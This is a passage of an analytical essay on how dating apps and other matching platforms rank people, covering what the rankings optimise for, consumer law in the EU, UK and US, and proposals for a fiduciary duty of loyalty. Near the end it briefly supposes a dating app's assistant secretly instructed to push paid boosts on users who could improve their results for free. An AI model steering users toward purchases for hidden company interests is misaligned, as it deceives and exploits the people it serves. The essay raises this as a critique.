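Effects on people's lives are harder to detect in feeds, because any one ranking change makes little difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that a change typically moves broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being. A dating app has a better chance of finding an effect, since a new relationship is a large, specific event that people can easily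 report.

### Letting users steer

Platforms can also give users controls, such as a button for seeing less of something. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users use any control other than choosing whom to follow. Defaults have much more influence. According to an internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts on posts, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

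Rare signals can still be useful. When Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what other people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

Without a suitable button, users can teach the software by refusing what it offers. Shirali calculates how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. Suppose a rewarding recommendation is worth 5 to a user and a tempting one is worth 4, but the software prefers the tempting kind because it holds people's attention for longer. Turning down a tempting item costs the user 4. If the software then switches to rewarding items, the user gains 1 from every later recommendation. The general rule is

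recommendations the user must take into account = value of a rewarding item / (value of a rewarding item − value of a tempting item)

This gives 5 in the example, and would give 10 if the tempting item were worth 4.5. Users who don't look that far ahead accept every tempting item, and the software keeps supplying them.

A small button can reduce how far ahead the user has to look. Suppose clicking it lowers the user's utility by 0.1, and a tempting item holds people for ten minutes while a rewarding one holds them for four. The user can then accept tempting items slightly less than 40% of the time and click the button whenever one appears. This gives the user a utility of about 1.5 per tempting item, compared with zero for refusing them all. With the button, the user has to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5.

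The burden falls mainly on people with unusual tastes. If enough other users want the same thing, the software in Shirali's model offers it from the start and nobody has to give anything up. The model also assumes that users know what is good for them and that the software already interprets refusals correctly.

Users may find it harder to steer a dating app's recommendations if the software learns from dates rather than swipes. Five recommendations may take only a few seconds to swipe through, but could take months if each one involves a date. Someone who hopes to have left the app by then has little reason to turn down an enjoyable date to train the software.

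### The "Better Feeds" proposals

Users have to do most of the work when they steer the software themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by researchers and policy experts convened by a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, puts the responsibility on platforms. To find out what people value over the long term, it argues, platforms need data other than engagement, such as surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that they:

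- publish the data and weights in their ranking, their measures of long-term value, and the measures they use to judge product teams;
- let users choose between recommenders, at least one of which aims at long-term value;
- continuously run experiments that exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results, and have an independent auditor check them.

These proposals address social media feeds, so some need adapting for matching platforms. Users would learn less from published weights than it might seem. Someone who read that a dating app gave half its weight to good dates might expect to see Sam first, but the app would still show Robin first. Users could learn more from the measures a company uses to judge its teams, because a team rewarded for daily visits will probably find ways to increase them whatever the published weights are.

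Letting users choose their recommender is also harder when both sides must accept a match. If Robin asks for as many replies as possible and Sam asks for a lasting relationship, the app has to decide whose choice counts when deciding whether to introduce them. It could require a good score from both recommenders, but Robin and Sam would then each get only part of what they chose.

### What AI matchmaking aims at

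Dating companies have presented new AI features as a way to find more compatible people. Better prediction helps users only if the software predicts something they care about. Hinge's *Evolving Together* (2025) says the company's new deep-learning recommender is better at predicting "mutual compatibility", but the result it reports is a double-digit increase in mutual likes.

Tinder presented its own system, Chemistry, in March 2026. According to eWeek's *Tinder's Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches*, Chemistry offers a daily recommendation based on users' profiles, their answers to questions and what they do in the app. If users agree, it also looks for their interests in the photos on their phones. A related feature, Learning Mode, adjusts recommendations as people use the app. Tinder can learn about people's tastes from these data, but little about how their dates went.

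Tinder measures its progress partly by the number of conversations it calls Sparks. Match Group says this number had risen substantially by July 2026 from a year earlier, after changes to the recommendation algorithms.

Grindr, a dating app and social network for gay people, charges $120 a month for Edge, which uses AI to judge how compatible two profiles are and recommend dates. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) reports that subscribers make up fewer than 10% of Grindr's users but bring in more than 80% of its revenue, and that the chief executive, George Arison, wants more premium members. People who pay $120 a month may cancel quickly if the recommendations are bad, which gives Grindr a reason to make them good. But the monthly fee is the same however well the dates go.

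AI could be more useful for collecting answers. Some workshop participants thought an assistant that understood ordinary language might get around the low use of controls, because users could tell it what they wanted. Others doubted that people who won't press a button would write whole sentences. Dating apps have some advantage here, since people often like to talk about a date they have just been on.

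### Whether the new target would last

A report of a good date is still a proxy for a lasting match and, like Sparks, counts most for people who keep searching. Software that aimed for good reports would learn to recommend someone who is charming on first dates but never wants a relationship. The app could ask whether couples were still together after six months, but far fewer couples would reach that point, and the software would wait much longer to learn from them. MRet avoids this wait by using data on who returns the following month, which is easy to collect but is weak evidence about relationships.

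The company also writes the questions, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can try different wordings until an innocuous one supports a decision it wants to justify. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Facebook was trying to reduce harmful posts, but a dating app could use the same method to find a question that drew more positive answers as usage rose.

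Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey-based predictions was associated with better long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. If the platforms are right, a video platform paid for usage has a financial reason to use surveys. A dating app has a weaker one, because good dates keep some frustrated users from quitting but lead other users to cancel.

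Match Group has accepted some loss of revenue so far. It predicted in its *MTCH Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that Tinder's revenue would fall about as fast in 2026 as in 2025 while the company made further changes. If the growth it expects later doesn't come, the company can change the ranking weights back without telling users, who would see only a different set of profiles.

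## Consumer law on addictive design, subscriptions and ranking

A company may need a legal reason not to quietly reverse an improvement to its ranking. Law can regulate the interface (the buttons, notifications and payment pages that users see). It can also regulate the ranking itself, by limiting what data the software uses or what it optimizes for. Most of the rules below cover the interface or billing, and those that regulate ranking most directly rarely apply to dating apps.

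| Rule | Whom it covers | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act: manipulative interfaces | Online platforms, except small companies | Interface |
| EU Digital Services Act: ranking parameters | Online platforms, except small companies | Ranking, but only through disclosure |
| EU Digital Services Act: risk assessment, ranking without profiling | Platforms with 45 million monthly EU users | Effects of the ranking and the data it uses |
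| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Businesses that target EU consumers | Interface and billing, possibly some rankings |
| UK subscription rules | Businesses that sell subscriptions to consumers | Billing |
| New York and California feed laws | Services that show feeds to minors | Data the ranking uses |

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Dating apps and job boards generally count as "online platforms" under it because they show users' profiles or vacancies to anyone who signs up. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the ban excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Consumer law already covers subscription sales to consumers, so Article 25 adds little protection against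 tricks on a dating app's payment page.

Article 27 requires a platform to state in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its recommendations, and why they matter as much as they do. If the platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them. It doesn't have to offer more than one, though, and it may design the ranking to serve any goal. An app could say that it favours recently active people because they are more likely to reply. That might be true, but the company might also have found that showing active people leads to more renewals.

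Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year the systemic risks they create, including serious harm to people's mental and physical well-being, and how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. They must reduce the risks, if necessary by changing these systems, and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission's first list of these platforms, from April 2023, included LinkedIn but no dating app.

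These duties can apply to what a ranking is designed to achieve. Ströbele Romero (2026) mentions in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that the Commission criticised TikTok's recommendation system as harmful in early November 2026. It is less clear that the duties would cover delayed matches. If LinkedIn's software kept people looking for work two months longer than necessary, the delay would cost them a lot of money but might not amount to a systemic risk.

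If the right to a ranking without profiling were extended to dating apps, it would help users only a little. In Gieselmann's example, if all users switched from the platform's most profitable ranking to random introductions, they would gain less than a quarter of what they could gain if the platform used its data to pair like with like at once.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) on 11 November 2026 (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on it. Under the timetable in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

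Unlike Article 25 of the DSA, the DFA would apply to every business with an online interface. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds that it would cover any trader targeting EU consumers, wherever the trader is based, so Tinder and Hinge would have to comply. But the DFA would protect only consumers, so an employer who paid a job board and got a poor list of candidates could not rely on it.

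Under the present directive, a practice is unfair only if it affects a "transactional decision", such as a purchase. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that urging people to stay online longer than they intended doesn't directly count. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DFA would make clear that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision. This change could matter a good deal, mainly for people who use an app for free and see advertisements, because a paying subscriber already makes a purchase at each renewal.

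The proposal would also make addictive design a legal category. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before the DFA and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's online safety that came out two months before the DFA. Article 17 of the DFA covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, misleading push notifications and certain interactions with AI. Companies could keep these features if they let users turn them off. The Commission could add other features later without a new law.

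On a dating app, the obvious feature to switch off is the endless stack of profiles. The app might then show 20 people and stop. The user would probably swipe less, but the app would still choose the 20 and could leave out the most promising ones.

Earlier ideas dealt more directly with ranking. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* records that in early 2025 the Commission was considering a right to opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations. *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report* describes surveys that tested a duty of "fairness by design", which could have required companies to assess their recommendation systems in advance. Neither idea appears among the examples reported from Article 17. A regulator might still argue that a ranking trained to maximise swipes is a feature that encourages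 compulsive use. That would be the most direct way to apply the DFA to a ranking designed to increase usage, but it would not cover a platform that delayed good matches without making anyone swipe compulsively.

The DFA's rules on personalised prices are similarly narrow. They would ban prices based on profiling only if the prices were reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable people and the company knew with reasonable certainty that it was dealing with such people. Charging higher prices to Tinder users over 30 would normally remain legal. But the proposal widens the concept of vulnerability to include a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement, which might protect a recent widow if the app knew about her loss.

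Busch says the rules for AI agents are meant to leave consumers in control of automated purchases. They would presumably cover an agent that bought boosts for its user. They would not affect an app's own AI that chooses whom to recommend, because it buys nothing.

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for infringements that affect many EU countries. For Match Group, 6% of 2025 revenue is about $209 million, or 15 times what it paid to settle the case over Match.com's six-month guarantee.

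### Who has to turn the features off

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports an estimate from the Commission's impact assessment that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The measures also cover other practices, such as false claims that a shop is running out of stock, so we can't tell from the total how much the off switch would contribute, let alone its use on dating apps.

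Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that the law would still leave people to protect themselves from practices companies design and profit from. The Commission considered making companies switch addictive features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, expects the off switch to become another "stupid cookie banner".

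Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, replied that addictive design can harm adults too, but that many of them like some of these features, such as streaks for exercising or learning a language. In the public consultation, however, 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Of those who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be off by default. But people who answer a consultation on this subject are probably more worried about it than the average user.

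Turning addictive features off by default could matter more than giving users a switch to turn them off. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% chose to, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Suppose people treated addictive features the same way, and turning the features off raised a user's benefit from 0 to 3, as in the example from Kleinberg and colleagues' model. An off switch would then raise the average benefit by 0.02, while turning the features off by default would raise it by 1.05. This assumes that people who turned the features back on gained nothing from them, which Virkkunen disputes.

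### Subscription contracts

The DFA would also regulate how people enter and leave subscriptions. A free trial would turn into a paid contract only if the customer expressly agreed at the end. Companies would have to send reminders before renewals and let customers cancel online in a few clicks. Busch welcomes the rule on trials but points out that it covers only free ones, so a company could avoid it by charging €1 for the trial.

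The United Kingdom's rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Lewis Silkin's *The consumer law revolution continues in the EU* (2025) notes that the Act was coming into force in April 2025, but the government delayed the chapter on subscriptions until at least autumn 2026. That chapter requires clear information before the contract, reminders at least every six months and a simple way to cancel. Customers get 14 days to change their minds at the start, and another 14 when a free or reduced-price trial, such as one for £1, moves to the full price. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

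Rules like these can save people a lot of money, but they may not change a platform's incentive to prolong searches. Suppose a dating app charges $20 a month, and every user keeps paying for three months after they stop using it because they forget to cancel or can't work out how. A ten-month search then brings in $260 instead of $200, and a five-month search brings in $160 instead of $100. Easy cancellation saves each user $60, but the platform still earns $100 more from the longer search.

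The result is different if obstacles to cancelling mainly hold people who are still single. A promise of better matches next month on the cancellation page might persuade a disappointed user to stay, but probably not someone who has just found a partner. In the opening section's example, a fast app that nobody quit earned $100 per user, while a slow app that about 47% of users gave up on earned about $105. If each user who gave up paid for three more months, the slow app would earn about $134 per user. Easy cancellation would then remove most of the profit from delay, because frustrated users could leave when they wanted to.

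### Feeds and lawsuits in the United States

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that regulate ranking more directly, but only for minors. Both define an "addictive feed" roughly as one that chooses which posts to show based on information about the user or the user's device. With some exceptions, services may not show such a feed to a minor without a parent's consent.

The laws thus restrict the data a ranking uses, regardless of the ranking's purpose. Under this definition, a feed that uses a child's data to select posts the child would later be glad to have seen is addictive, while a feed that shows clickbait in order of publication is not.

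New York's restrictions depend on detailed rules from the state's attorney general, who published a draft in September 2025. The trade association NetChoice challenged the California law on free speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of that law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

Tinder and Hinge admit only adults, so these laws don't protect their users. Extending the definition to adult dating would make little sense anyway, since a matching platform's purpose is to choose people based on information about the user.

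Thousands of families, school districts and other plaintiffs have also sued social media companies over addictive design. In November 2023, a federal judge in California allowed claims about problems such as weak parental controls and the difficulty of deleting an account to proceed. The judge blocked claims that the companies' algorithms promoted addictive engagement, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for publishing what others post. State courts have been more open to such cases, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services.

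A law that set platforms' aims would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected speech, but it left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Those feeds might include a dating app that ranks people by predicted likes.

Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* describes a case that comes closer to the matching itself, a proposed class action in a federal court in New York. The plaintiff alleges that Match.com attracts subscribers by advertising that it can connect them with their "most compatible" matches, but doesn't first disclose that this feature costs extra. The complaint is about disclosure, so Match.com could have kept its best recommendations out of the basic subscription if it had stated the charge clearly before people subscribed.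 In Wittbrodt's model, a platform might similarly serve lower-paying members slowly to protect the price of the better option.

### Whether to ban addictive features

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue for strong rules in *Digital Fairness Act*. They say that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement, and that companies know far more than their users about how these designs work. If so, we cannot expect companies to drop them voluntarily. An app that dropped such a feature alone might also lose usage to its rivals, whereas a ban would apply to every app at once.

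Bans are also easier to enforce than general duties, because an inspector can open an app and see whether videos play automatically. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that leaving regulators to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments has not worked well, and contrasts the off switch with the DFA's list of ten deceptive practices that would always be illegal. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposed that features that encourage people to spend more time or money be off by default. It also called for a general duty of fairness, which might cover a usage objective that a list of features would miss.

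Technology companies, which would bear the cost of new rules, say that existing law is enough. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* describes this as the common message of Apple, Google, TikTok and others in the consultation. CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association, asked the Commission to enforce current rules consistently and to recognise the value of personalisation. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* reports that TikTok preferred risk-based rules to blanket bans on features.

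A better argument against bans is that the same feature can help or harm. A notification may bring someone back to an app they meant to leave alone, but it may also be how they learn that a date has been confirmed. A regulator could try to separate misleading notifications from useful ones, but that would require the case-by-case assessment that a ban was supposed to avoid.

A ban on endless swiping could lengthen the search. Suppose one profile in 3,000 leads to a lasting match. Someone who looks at 100 profiles a day will search for 30 days on average. If the app showed only 20 profiles a day and chose them no better, the average would rise to 150 days, and the company would collect five monthly payments instead of one. But Halaburda and colleagues found that people may be more willing to accept each other when everyone sees fewer profiles, which would shorten the search. The effect of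 a ban therefore depends on how people respond and how well the app chooses the 20 profiles.

A ban also leaves the usage objective in place. Software that can no longer use autoplay to raise daily visits will favour whatever else raises them. The DFA would partly address this problem. The Commission could extend the DFA's lists, and Sibony and colleagues note that the DFA would also forbid conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. But a company that held back good candidates would not be getting around the off switch, which never required it to show them.

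### Proving that a ranking withholds good matches

If lawmakers did forbid dating apps to withhold good matches, an investigator would have to compare an app's recommendations with the best ones possible for all users together, and people could reasonably disagree about what those were. Checking whether the app had shown each user the person it scored as most compatible would not be enough, because many users can share the same best match. If one woman were the best match for 100 men in a town and the app introduced her to 20 of them, the other 80 would not have met their best match, but no ranking could have paired her with all 100.

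Internal documents would help, but they could be ambiguous too. A company's engineers might write that their software aims to keep people active next month, but this alone wouldn't show that it works against users' interests. Kishimoto and colleagues' MRet is also designed to keep people active, by finding mutual likes for people who have few. The investigator would still need to know how the ranking treated people who were likely to find a partner and leave.

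A change in recommendations around the date of a renewal would be stronger evidence. What someone wants in a partner doesn't depend on their billing date, so if good candidates regularly appeared just before renewals and became scarce just after, the company would need to explain the pattern. A platform that slowed everyone down evenly, like Gieselmann's, would pass this test. A regulator could detect it by ordering a trial of a different ranking and asking people months later whether they had found a partner, but a small app might have too few users to give a clear answer.

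Investigators also need access to data. The DSA lets regulators demand explanations of how recommendation software works and gives approved researchers a right to data, but only for platforms with at least 45 million users. Users of smaller dating apps would depend on the DFA's general enforcement or on a lawsuit, which may end in private arbitration, as *Oksayan* did.

It may be easier to prove that a company misled people about what its ranking is designed to do. If an app told subscribers that it always showed the most compatible people first while its software demoted anyone likely to find a partner and leave, investigators could use documents and code to show the contradiction, without identifying the partner that any particular user had missed. But a vague slogan such as "designed to be deleted" might not be specific enough, and a company that promised nothing about its ranking would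 be safe from this charge. A proposed duty of loyalty would also bind such a company, because it would apply regardless of what the company had promised.

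## Making platforms owe their users a duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers also do work that their clients can rarely judge. The law therefore makes them fiduciaries, meaning they must put their clients' interests first. They must avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and clients can sue them if they breach these duties.

A court can find a breach of the duty of loyalty without proof that the client lost anything. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which the trustee also profits. The trustee is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because a conflict of interest influenced the decision. Under a similar rule for dating apps, users would not have to prove which partner they had missed.

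Fiduciary duties are rarely absolute. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch points out that a lawyer's client can give informed consent to most conflicts of interest, and that an agent can narrow its duties by contract.

### Two proposals for online services

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed applying this idea to companies that hold people's data. These "information fiduciaries" would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. According to an abstract reproduced in the blog post *Fiduciaries* (2020), Balkin argues that people depend on digital businesses that use their data to predict and control what they do. His later version covers any business that collects information from users in return for a service, whether or not they pay, so it would include dating apps and job boards.

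Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020) propose a duty of loyalty that is less tied to data and would also forbid companies to design digital tools in ways that conflict with users' best interests. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) turns the proposal into a model statute for US states. The statute would let a company pursue its own interests until its design or use of data gave it a disproportionate share of the benefits relative to the risks its users bore. The losses that count include loneliness, opportunity costs and "attention theft" (exploiting people's biases to keep them engaged), all of which could result from a year of poor introductions.

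The duty extends only as far as people have made themselves vulnerable to the company. Google would not have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, for example, but a dental health app might. A dating app would presumably be responsible for its introductions, but not for how well a couple got along after leaving the app.

A company could not avoid the duty by asking for consent, as a lawyer can. But it would be hard to predict what a court would call disproportionate. Richards and colleagues quote the test in two versions, one of which says "significantly disproportionate".

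US legislators have proposed versions of the duty several times, including in the Data Care Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2018, and the New York Privacy Act. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 got through committee, but Congress did not pass it. One of its titles, "Duty of Loyalty", contained no general ban on conflicts of interest, according to Richards and colleagues. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists a 2025 North Carolina chatbot bill under the same heading. None of these bills appears to have become law.

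### Directors, shareholders and the business model

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known critique of Balkin's proposal. Its first objection is that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money if the company does what is best for users. Suppose a better ranking would help people find partners sooner but shorten their subscriptions. Directors might seem to betray the shareholders by approving it or the users by rejecting it.

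Tuch replies that the two duties fall on different parties. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders, while Balkin would impose a duty to users on the corporation itself. Directors must also keep the corporation within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. If a statute required the corporation to be loyal to users, directors would therefore have to make sure it complied.

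Courts also rarely punish directors because their company earned too little. Tuch cites the view that, outside corporate takeovers, this has happened only once, in a 1919 case against Ford Motor Company. Henry Ford had testified that the company existed to do good and only "incidentally to make money".

Tuch's reply is stronger, but it depends on a new law. Shareholders who care about a company's wider effects can't easily get the same result under existing law. In a case against Meta's directors, Vice Chancellor Laster rejected the argument that directors must consider how the company affects its shareholders' other investments.

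Khan and Pozen's second objection is harder to answer. They argue in *Symposium* that Facebook will have little reason to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers. They fear that calling such companies fiduciaries would distract lawmakers from changing the companies' business models or reducing their market power. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, replies on the TeachPrivacy blog that Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally, because he wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law instead of applying it directly.

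Tuch answers that strong temptation is a reason to impose fiduciary duties. Goldman Sachs, for instance, owes them to clients whose money it manages, despite its many conflicts of interest. But Tuch admits that the big financial firms have largely kept their business models, apparently in part because clients consent to conflicts and nobody enforces some of the duties. This supports Khan and Pozen's worry. A dating app could likewise keep its monthly fees, add a consent box and change very little, unless the law ruled out consent, as the model statute does.

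Another of their objections applies less well to dating apps. They say that Facebook provides access to a network, whereas doctors and lawyers make individual judgements for each client. A dating app makes such a judgement whenever it chooses whom to recommend. Users also provide most of the app's income, but the dating app paradox means this doesn't remove the conflict.

### The best candidates behind a higher price

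A loyal lawyer can charge more for extra work, so a loyal app could presumably sell a premium service. Suppose an app sells the slow and fast services from the opening section as two plans, with a 10% monthly chance of a lasting match for $20 and a 20% chance for $40. If the premium plan's odds are better because a human matchmaker works only for its members, they are paying for extra work. But if the software has already identified the most promising candidates for everyone and the app withholds them from members on the cheaper plan, those members search for five months longer on average, even though helping them would cost the app almost nothing.

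The app has a financial reason not to give everyone the faster search for $20 a month, because doing so would cost it $100 per user. Under the model statute, a court would have to weigh the company's extra $100 against the user's five months, and people could reasonably disagree about the answer. Traditional fiduciary law might allow the arrangement if users understood and agreed to it.

The most sought-after people can't meet everyone, so the app has to ration introductions to them. It could do this by price or by how well people suit each other. If it sells introductions to the highest payer, the sought-after people, who are also users, may lose out too, because they may miss someone more suitable who chose the cheaper plan.

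### Popular users and likely rejections

Suppose an app shows Alex, a very popular user, to 200 people who each have a 1% chance of a mutual like. This produces two mutual likes on average. If the app had instead shown each of them someone with whom the chance was 5%, it would have produced ten on average.

Showing Alex might still be loyal. If a mutual like with Alex is worth 10 to these users and one with the other person is worth 1, the expected benefit is 0.10 from seeing Alex and 0.05 from seeing the other person. But the app may have chosen Alex because attractive faces keep people swiping. On Lange's account, this motive would make the choice disloyal even though the users benefited. The same choice might pass Richards and colleagues' test, which compares benefits and risks.

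The delay in Gieselmann's model would probably fail both tests, because the platform arranges certain rejections to collect more fees.

Alex, too, may not want attention from 200 people. A matching platform exists to serve both sides, so it can't avoid conflicts between them the way a lawyer can, by refusing to act for both sides of a dispute. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. Richards and colleagues propose that companies put the most vulnerable groups first, considering characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and otherwise avoid preferential treatment. Under this rule, an app might have to act if its ranking hid members of one race.

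A duty of loyalty offers less guidance when the conflict is between popular and unpopular users. Suppose an app can show two people's profiles a total of 100 times, and viewers like the first person 10% of the time and the second 2%. If the app shows each profile 50 times, the first person gets five likes and the second gets one. To give them equal numbers of likes, the app would have to show the first about 17 times and the second about 83 times, and each would get fewer than two. Either division could count as avoiding preferential treatment.

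A duty of loyalty can still rule out some reasons for choosing a division. A loyal dating app could not favour men merely because they are more likely to pay, regardless of which division is fairest.

On a job board, the model statute would protect candidates but not the companies that pay to recruit them, because the duty covers only individuals who entrust the platform with their data or online experiences. The board could breach the duty by serving employers at the candidates' expense, but employers would have no claim under it if the board served candidates at the employers' expense.

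### A reminder to someone who has just started dating

Two people tell an app that their first date went well, and both stop opening it. A week later, the app notifies each of them that someone new has liked them.

If the software used a new couple's answers to single them out because new couples often cancel, the company would be using their data against them. That would breach Balkin's duty as well as Richards and Hartzog's. The model statute also counts damage to relationships as a harm.

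The case is less clear if the app sends the same reminder to everybody who has been inactive for a week. Someone who has had one good date may still be looking, and some recipients will be glad to hear about the new like. The person who sent it also wants an answer. Under the model statute, the company has to consider the interests of a reasonable user, so it would not need to know what each person wanted. It could pause reminders after a good date and let people turn them back on, or ask people whether they want them.

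The couple might also forget to cancel their subscriptions. The model statute forbids companies to betray their users but does not create a general duty to help them, so the company might not have to remind them. A traditional fiduciary has to disclose important facts that clients need to protect their interests, which might include an approaching renewal.

### How a breach could be found

Lange writes about AI assistants that people use over long periods and does not extend the argument to digital platforms generally, but Lange's test is still useful here. A company becomes a fiduciary when it undertakes to act in someone's interest and that person reasonably relies on it. The design of the service can show the undertaking even if the company denies it in the contract. Hinge's slogan, "designed to be deleted", could therefore help to show that users had reason to trust the company.

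An investigator could then look at what the company trains its ranking to achieve. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure, and the table adds examples from dating.

| Measure | Dating example | Is it a breach of loyalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that tracks users' benefit | Whether couples are still together after six months | No |
| Satisfaction, an imperfect proxy | Whether a first date went well | Only if the company knows the measure is failing and keeps it to protect usage |
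| Engagement tied to retention or revenue | Whether people log in next month | Yes, if it shapes the ranking |

The last row seems to include Kishimoto and colleagues' MRet, even though it might benefit many users who get few mutual likes. A rule that requires no proof of harm is easier to enforce, but it can also prohibit a ranking that helps people.

Lange says a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must stop the conflict from influencing its decisions, and if that also fails, it must end the activity. A dating app might eliminate the conflict by changing how it charges. Otherwise, it could separate the people who design the ranking from those responsible for revenue, record the reasons for each change to the ranking, and let outsiders review those reasons.

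Internal experiments could provide the most direct evidence of disloyalty. Suppose a company tries a new ranking in one country and finds that the share of users with a partner after a year rises from 20% to 25%, while revenue falls by 8%. If the company then drops the ranking and its employees mention only the revenue in their emails, an investigator would have strong evidence that it was disloyal. A record made at the time would also protect a company that dropped the ranking for a better reason, such as more reports of harassment.

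A company that feared such evidence might stop asking whether people had found partners. Lange therefore proposes a separate duty of care, which a company breaches if it could reasonably discover a harm but chooses not to look. If the company says looking would cost too much, independent reviewers should be able to examine its data and cost estimates and publish what they find. Lange would bar reviewers with commercial ties to the company, so a regulator or another body would probably have to pay for the reviews.

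### AI agents that work for one side

Legal scholars have also begun to apply the duty of loyalty to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that the hidden instructions companies routinely give their AI systems can put the company's interests above the user's.

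An agent can be helpful without being loyal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) mentions an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission, which creates a conflict of interest even if customers like what they buy. Similarly, a dating app might secretly instruct its assistant to recommend a paid boost to anyone who complains about getting few likes. The boost might work, but if a better photograph would help as much for free, a loyal assistant would suggest that first.

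An independent agent could owe its loyalty to one user, much as each side in a dispute has its own lawyer. Two people's agents could then decide together whether to introduce them, and neither would have to serve both sides. But the agents could choose only from the profiles the platform let them see. If the law gave them access to every profile, thousands of strangers' agents could see each user's personal details, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty of confidentiality that Balkin also proposes.
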